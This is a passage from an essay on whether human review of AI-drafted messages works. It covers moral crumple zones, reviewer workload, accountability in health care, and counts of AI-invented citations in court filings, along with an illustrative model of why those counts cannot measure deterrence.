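Green wrote about government algorithms, such as those that help officials decide who receives a benefit, so his argument doesn't fully apply to messages. Many organisations would use AI drafts whether or not a law required review. There, a requirement may add a check without making the tool more acceptable, and even a reviewer who catches a third of harmful drafts prevents some harm. Green's objection applies best when people adopt a tool only because they believe the review works, as the hospital board did.

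He proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives could then examine that case and reject it. An organisation that uses AI drafts could gather this kind of evidence by testing its reviewers before launch. It might find that they need better information, or that a drafting tool is unsuitable for some messages.

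### Who gets the blame when review fails?

Review can also shift blame onto people who had little power to prevent the harm. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, blaming this person protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Naito writes that the person "absorbs responsibility without retaining meaningful control".

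Whether a reviewer is a crumple zone depends on what they could have done. Suppose Priya approves the cancellation reply with its false midnight deadline. If she could have checked the price list in ten seconds but didn't, she deserves some of the blame. If her employer never gave her access to the list, blaming her for the deadline makes little sense. In either case, the employer bears most of the responsibility if it instructed the model to create urgency.

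Workload matters as much as information. Naito's basic condition for proper review is that:

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of items to review, *L* the time that one proper review takes, and *C* the time available. If a support team receives 240 drafts a day, each needs two minutes, and its reviewers have four hours between them, they need 480 minutes but have only 240. They can review half of the drafts properly or rush through all of them. Their names will still be on all 240 messages.

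Patent examiners provide some evidence that trained, accountable and experienced professionals let their standards slip when they have less time. Naito describes research on promotions that reduced the hours examiners had for each application. After these promotions, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

Naito's formula is theoretical, and nobody has measured its values for real reviewers. It is aimed at fields such as courts and patent offices, where anyone can submit as much as they like. A clinic has more control over its workload, because the number of messages depends on the number of patients. But the condition still has to hold for each physician's daily workload, including messages they answer after hours.

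An organisation can decide in advance who is responsible if something goes wrong. Mourão and Juliasse (2026), in *Accountability for large language models in health care*, propose that hospitals name responsible people at the vendor, the institution and the clinical service for every foreseeable kind of failure. They also want reviewers to have the time, authority and support to reject what the model produces. Otherwise, they argue, oversight that exists only on paper does not reduce the risk and only hides who will be responsible after harm occurs.

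Their proposal could apply to the draft in Biro's study that missed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis. The vendor might be responsible for a model that regularly overlooks emergencies and for telling the hospital about known weaknesses. A named medical director would be responsible for approving the tool for urgent messages and for giving physicians enough time. The physician would be responsible for reading the parent's message, which described the warning signs. All three could have failed, and a failure by one wouldn't excuse the others.

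Mourão and Juliasse also want hospitals to monitor how often reviewers override the model, how long they take, and whether they drift towards agreeing with it almost every time. These measures would give the medical director a reason to investigate before a patient comes to harm, though they can't prove that reviewers are catching errors. The proposal is untested, and naming people for every failure could become another form that staff fill in without much thought.

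Removing the reviewer wouldn't necessarily let an organisation escape responsibility. Another California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) paper describes a California law under which someone who developed, modified or used an AI can't defend themselves in court by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't determine how a court should divide the blame among a reviewer, their employer and a vendor.

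### Does personal liability make people check?

The natural reply to Elish is that someone has to be responsible, and that people check more carefully when their own reputation and career are at stake. A physician who could lose a licence has a strong reason to read the draft. Holding people responsible may make them more careful even if the blame is sometimes unfair.

Court filings are a strong test of whether personal responsibility makes people careful. A lawyer who signs a document for a US federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. A judge can fine a lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist, and other lawyers and clients will probably hear about it. Checking is fairly easy, because a lawyer can look up each case in a database.

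In 2023, after news spread that a New York lawyer had cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT, the programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to "inoculate" other professionals against the same mistake. He called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025).

He was writing about a database run by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, which lists court decisions in cases where someone relied on AI-invented material. beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* gives an early total of 121. By late December 2025 there were about 712, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The most recent published count, from Vaquill AI (2026), is 2,184 cases as of 10 October 2026, about three times the December total. Of these, 1,492 were in the United States.

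These cases show that personal liability doesn't stop everyone. Some lawyers have signed filings with invented citations long after the risk became well known. But the total overstates the problem among lawyers, because many of the people in the database were representing themselves and had no law licence to lose. One of them, according to an entry on Charlotin's site, cited three invented cases in a dispute with a teachers' association and received a warning. A Stanford CIS analysis of the American cases excluded self-represented people so that it could focus on lawyers, and noted that new cases were arriving so quickly that its data were out of date almost immediately.

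### Why can't the count measure deterrence?

The database can't show whether liability deters carelessness, because it contains only failures that led to a court decision, and we would need to know how often lawyers fail to check. Charlotin states that it doesn't cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court filings. It leaves out lawyers who find an invented case and delete it, as well as those whose invented cases nobody notices.

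The number of recorded cases depends on four things:

recorded cases = *N* × *f* × (1 − *c*) × *d*

Here *N* is the number of filings that people prepare with AI, *f* is the share of drafts with an invented citation, *c* is the share of those that the lawyer fixes, and *d* is the share of the remaining ones that end up in a recorded decision. Only *c* describes how well lawyers check. In this invented example, they become much more careful while the number of cases rises:

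| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Drafts with an invented citation (10%) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that lawyers fix | 80% | 95% |
| Filings submitted with an invented citation | 200 | 500 |
| Recorded cases (half of those submitted) | 100 | 250 |

The share of AI-assisted filings that reach the court with an invented citation falls from 2% to 0.5%, yet the database becomes two and a half times as large. The number of cases could also fall while lawyers became more careless, if better models invented far fewer citations. Judges and opposing lawyers may also have become more suspicious since 2023, which would raise *d* and make the total grow even if lawyers behaved as before.

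Even specialist software can invent material in a substantial share of drafts. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those rates are for answers to research questions, not whole filings, so they can't simply be used as *f*, but they suggest that a lawyer who never checks would probably run into trouble before long.

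A rate would be more informative than a count. Naito reports that about one in twenty papers accepted at two leading computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that AI had probably invented. The authors had put their names on those papers, and the references also got past peer reviewers. But this rate doesn't show how much being named deterred the authors, because nobody knows how many invented references they would have left in if they had been anonymous.

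Measuring deterrence requires comparing people who face different consequences. UNC Law Library mentions a new Florida rule that requires court filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite exist. Researchers could compare the share of citations that are invented in random samples of filings from Florida and from states without such a rule, before and after Florida's took effect. If the share fell faster in Florida, the rule would be a likely cause. This would measure the effect of an explicit promise to check, since Florida's lawyers were already responsible for their filings.

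The result would be about invented citations, and liability may do much less to prevent manipulation, because fear of punishment depends partly on the chance of being caught. In court, an opposing lawyer has good reason to look up the cases, and anyone can confirm that one doesn't exist. A customer who stays because of Priya's midnight deadline has no one like that to check the reply, and may never learn that the price was the same the next morning. If the reply made them feel guilty about their coach instead, there would be no record to look up. Priya has little to fear from signing the message unless her employer reads some of those replies and tells her that this kind of pressure counts as a failure.
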